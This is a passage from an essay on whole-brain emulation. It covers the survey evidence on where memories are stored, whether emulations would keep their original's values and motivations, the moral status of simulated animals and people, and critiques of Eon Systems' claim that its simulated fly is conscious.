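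For larger brains, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a method that would deliberately make composites. Researchers would learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, then apply those rules to brains whose activity they can't fully record. An emulated mouse would have its own wiring, but its physiology would come from rules learned on other animals. It would probably still seek food and avoid cats. But if the original mouse was unusually bold because its neurons responded strongly to some chemical, the emulation would be only as bold as an average mouse unless that difference was visible in the scan.

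Andregg says Eon plans to scan the brain and body of the same animal. This would give the simulated fly a matching body, but the strengths of its synapses would still be unknown.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

In 2016, a group of memory researchers wrote that there was a clear consensus that the brain stores memories in particular assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, checked this by surveying neuroscientists. They reached 273 people who had published on the physical traces of memories, of whom 33 responded, and 3,830 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference, of whom 279 responded. Of these 312 respondents, 230 finished the survey.

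About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than in molecular details. Only 46% agreed that a static snapshot of a brain, detailed down to individual molecules, would be enough even in principle to read out a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, and 32% disagreed. Such a snapshot would hold far more information than a connectome.

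Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and extreme cold, assuming that the procedure had worked perfectly. The median respondent thought there was a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. When asked how likely an emulation was to accurately reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour, the median respondent said 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the animal itself. Respondents apparently thought that an emulation made without the animal's own recordings would lose something important.

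Many respondents thought success unlikely and many thought it likely, with answers clustering around 10% and 75%, so the figure of 41% does not describe a shared opinion. The median was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% among the conference group, but with so few memory researchers this difference could be due to chance. Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' answers closely followed their own, which suggests that many don't realise how divided the field is. The median respondent expected an emulated roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

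The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists do not agree on which features of the brain they would have to copy, but much weaker evidence about where memories are stored. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". Around nine in ten of the people contacted did not respond, but strong views about emulation probably didn't determine who took part, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

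For some operations, doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients still have their memories afterwards, so long-term memories can't depend on continuous activity. Synapses are the leading candidate for storing them. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews the research and finds that most studies support this idea, but conclusive evidence is still missing.

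None of this evidence directly concerns motivation. A patient who recovers from deep cooling still has the same stomach, glands and hormones, so their wanting breakfast doesn't show that brain structure was enough to preserve the desire. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about memory, but a preference requires more than memory. An emulated fly might still associate an odour with sugar but have nothing that made it want sugar. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also point out that the whole-brain fly model reproduced instinctive feeding, not anything an individual fly had learned.

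### Would an emulated person keep their values?

The argument that an emulation would share the original person's values is that those values depend on the physical workings of the brain, which the emulation reproduces. Andregg relies on this argument when he promotes uploading as a better option than opaque AI systems whose goals people can only hope are good. He thinks a successful upload would have its original's values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions.

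If "emulation" means a copy that would choose as the person would in every situation, then an emulation has the person's values almost by definition. The practical worry is that a copy could seem faithful to everyone who tested it and still have different values.

Suppose a person does something whenever its benefit exceeds its cost, and the emulation undervalues every benefit by 10%. Both face 100 opportunities that each cost 10 units of effort, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 20. The person takes about 50 of them. The emulation takes only those with a benefit above 11.1, which is about 44. They agree on 94 of the 100, but in the other six the emulation always declines what the person accepts, and over the years it would become a noticeably less willing person. Random errors would push some choices one way and some the other, so the general tendency would hardly change.

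Linssen and Koene want to test emulations on many different skills. An emulation with this fault might still pass, because it could speak, remember and calculate perfectly. Linssen and Koene also warn that errors too small to notice individually can have large effects when combined.

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum gives a reason to expect copying errors in motivation in particular. A connectome leaves out chemical modulation, and drugs that act on the brain's chemistry can make people calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. So a copy of only the wiring might lack what made the original energetic or patient. Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome could really duplicate you if it was "a sickly sloth" and you were full of energy and ideas.

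He also argues, more radically, that an upload might not want anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If feelings depend on the chemistry of living neurons, an upload would have no desires. It could still calculate, but it would do nothing of its own accord, and nobody would know how to motivate it. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action.

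These two arguments are not equally strong. Modellers could answer the first by adding the missing chemistry, although this would require much more data and remove the main attraction of emulation, that nobody has to understand the brain to copy it. The second depends on a disputed theory of feeling, which Mandelbaum doesn't claim is true. Its prediction that an accurate emulation would do nothing is also odd. If the model reproduced the causes of the person's speech and movement, its simulated body would get up and make breakfast, whether or not it felt any desire to eat. Mandelbaum could reply that this would be like a car's movement, which he attributes to the motives of the people who design and use cars.

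Many of a person's goals come from bodily needs, which a copy of the brain would not necessarily have. Mandelbaum thinks that anyone who could already copy a brain could fairly easily give the emulation senses, movement and objects to interact with. That may be enough for thinking, but programmers would also have to decide whether to simulate needs such as hunger, since an emulated person would run on electricity rather than food. If they left hunger out, an important part of the person's daily motivation would disappear. If they simulated it, they would have to decide how fast it grew and what satisfied it. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper says that she is her body as much as she is her thoughts, and Alan Jasanoff asks what would give a virtual life a sense of purpose.

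Living people's needs change too. Someone who loses their sense of smell may stop caring about food without becoming a different person. Similarly, an emulation could start with all of its original's values and then revise them for reasons the original would have understood. It would still have inherited those values, but we shouldn't expect them to stay the same for long.

Whoever runs the emulation could interfere with it. Andregg lists being "editable" among the attractions of an upload, and in the same sentence promises that it will keep your values. An operator could weaken a desire, or restart the emulation from last month's saved state and erase every preference it had formed since. They could also run a hundred copies in slightly different conditions and keep the one that worked hardest without complaining. That copy's dedication would come partly from the original person and partly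 from the operator's selection.

Operators might also change people's values just by cutting costs. Linssen and Koene expect competing companies to offer emulations at different prices, with different compromises between accuracy and cost. A cheap version might leave out chemical signals whose absence was hard to notice. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of conscious emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. This seems right for editing, because even a perfect scan would not stop operators from editing the emulation.

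### Do a simulation's goals count morally?

Would it be wrong to keep an emulated mouse in a maze it wanted to leave? In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. In a 2015 talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, he applied this to experiments, suggesting that a procedure too painful to carry out on a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one.

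Sandberg's proposal is a precaution, since he doesn't claim to know that emulations feel anything. It matters more for software than for animals because software is easy to copy. If there is one chance in a thousand that an emulated mouse feels pain, a painful experiment on a million copies is as bad, on average, as the same experiment on a thousand living mice. He is less hesitant about people. He told Live Science that a suffering human emulation would be as bad as a suffering human, and that if flawed early scans produced brain-damaged emulations, we would have a duty to look after them.

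Whether an emulation could feel anything depends partly on what consciousness is. Mandelbaum describes two leading theories that define a conscious state by its role. One requires that another thought be about the state, and the other that many of the mind's processes can use it. An emulation could meet either condition. A third theory ties consciousness to the particular electrical and chemical machinery of living brains, which a program lacks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch says that an emulation of an animal with feelings might have them too if it re-created all the same computations.

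Some philosophers think that a being can have moral status without feeling anything. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, it is far from settled whether consciousness is necessary, or even sufficient, for moral status. One reason to think it unnecessary is that people's lives can seem to go worse in ways they never feel. For example, a novelist wants honest readers, but her friends secretly mock the books they praise. She never finds out, but many people would say she is worse off because she didn't get what she wanted. If failing to get what one wants is bad in itself, a system with goals but no feelings could also be worse off.

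This view is hard to apply to a fly without including too much. The script with a number for sugar has an internal goal, and few people would think that an empty maze harms it. Defenders of the view can require more than a simple goal, such as the ability to reason about what to pursue. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* explains that rational capacities matter most on a broadly Kantian view, and the capacity for pleasure and pain on a broadly utilitarian one. An emulated person could have the rational capacities, but an emulated fly presumably couldn't, and neither can a living fly. So if goals without feeling are enough to protect flies, they seem to protect some very simple programs too.

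If Mandelbaum is right that wanting something involves feeling, that would remove much of the disagreement. A system without feelings would have no real wants to frustrate, only states that steer its behavior. The novelist, by contrast, does have feelings, though none about this particular failure.

Other writers think that no program could have moral status. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that software can't be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas every organism is a unique individual whose life runs in one direction. This would exclude even a perfect emulation. But being able to reset a system doesn't obviously make what happens before the reset unimportant. A patient who was in agony during an operation still suffered, even if a drug later erased the memory.

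### The claim that Eon's fly is conscious

Most of these writers are discussing emulations that don't exist, but Andregg made his claim about an existing simulation. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, he says that he and his collaborators think their fly is "conscious in a limited sense", since it can smell, see and taste. The Verge's reporter declined to discuss consciousness, and the experts in the article respond to the claim that Eon had uploaded an animal.

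Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, thought Eon had come nowhere near copying the fly's whole brain, because its model lacked details such as the strengths of the connections between neurons. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory in Montreal, called it an open question whether anyone can upload an animal at all.

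Andregg's reason is weak even without these objections. The simulated fly tastes in the sense that contact with virtual sugar makes certain model neurons fire, but a smoke alarm responds to smoke in a similar way. The case for sight is weaker, because Eon Systems says activity from the simulated eyes has little influence on what the fly does. Andregg was more careful in his original announcement, where he wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is and that Eon was working to give it a rich environment instead of a test box. It is hard to see how a fly that barely responds to what it sees, and largely lacks hunger, could benefit from a rich environment.

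Sandberg's proposal also gives little support to the claim, because it concerns emulations. Eon's fly reproduces a few pathways from taste or touch to movement, so the fair comparison is with those pathways, not a whole fly. For uncertain cases, Birch suggests in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) that we replace the question of whether a system is sentient with the less demanding question of whether it is a "sentience candidate", an investigation priority or neither. He counts living insects as candidates, according to Mind Matters' *Edge of Sentience Summarizes Research on Animals’, AIs’ Feelings* (2025), and thinks that insect farms should take welfare more seriously.

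The question will become harder if researchers give the simulated fly hunger and let it learn from its own senses, as the study of goals requires. Each addition would make it easier to test whether the fly had goals of its own, but would also make the fly more like an animal that might suffer. Researchers who reason by analogy would then conclude that they should treat the simulated fly as they treat living ones, which they routinely starve before experiments. If Birch is right that people take too little care of insects, these researchers would extend the same neglect to the copies.
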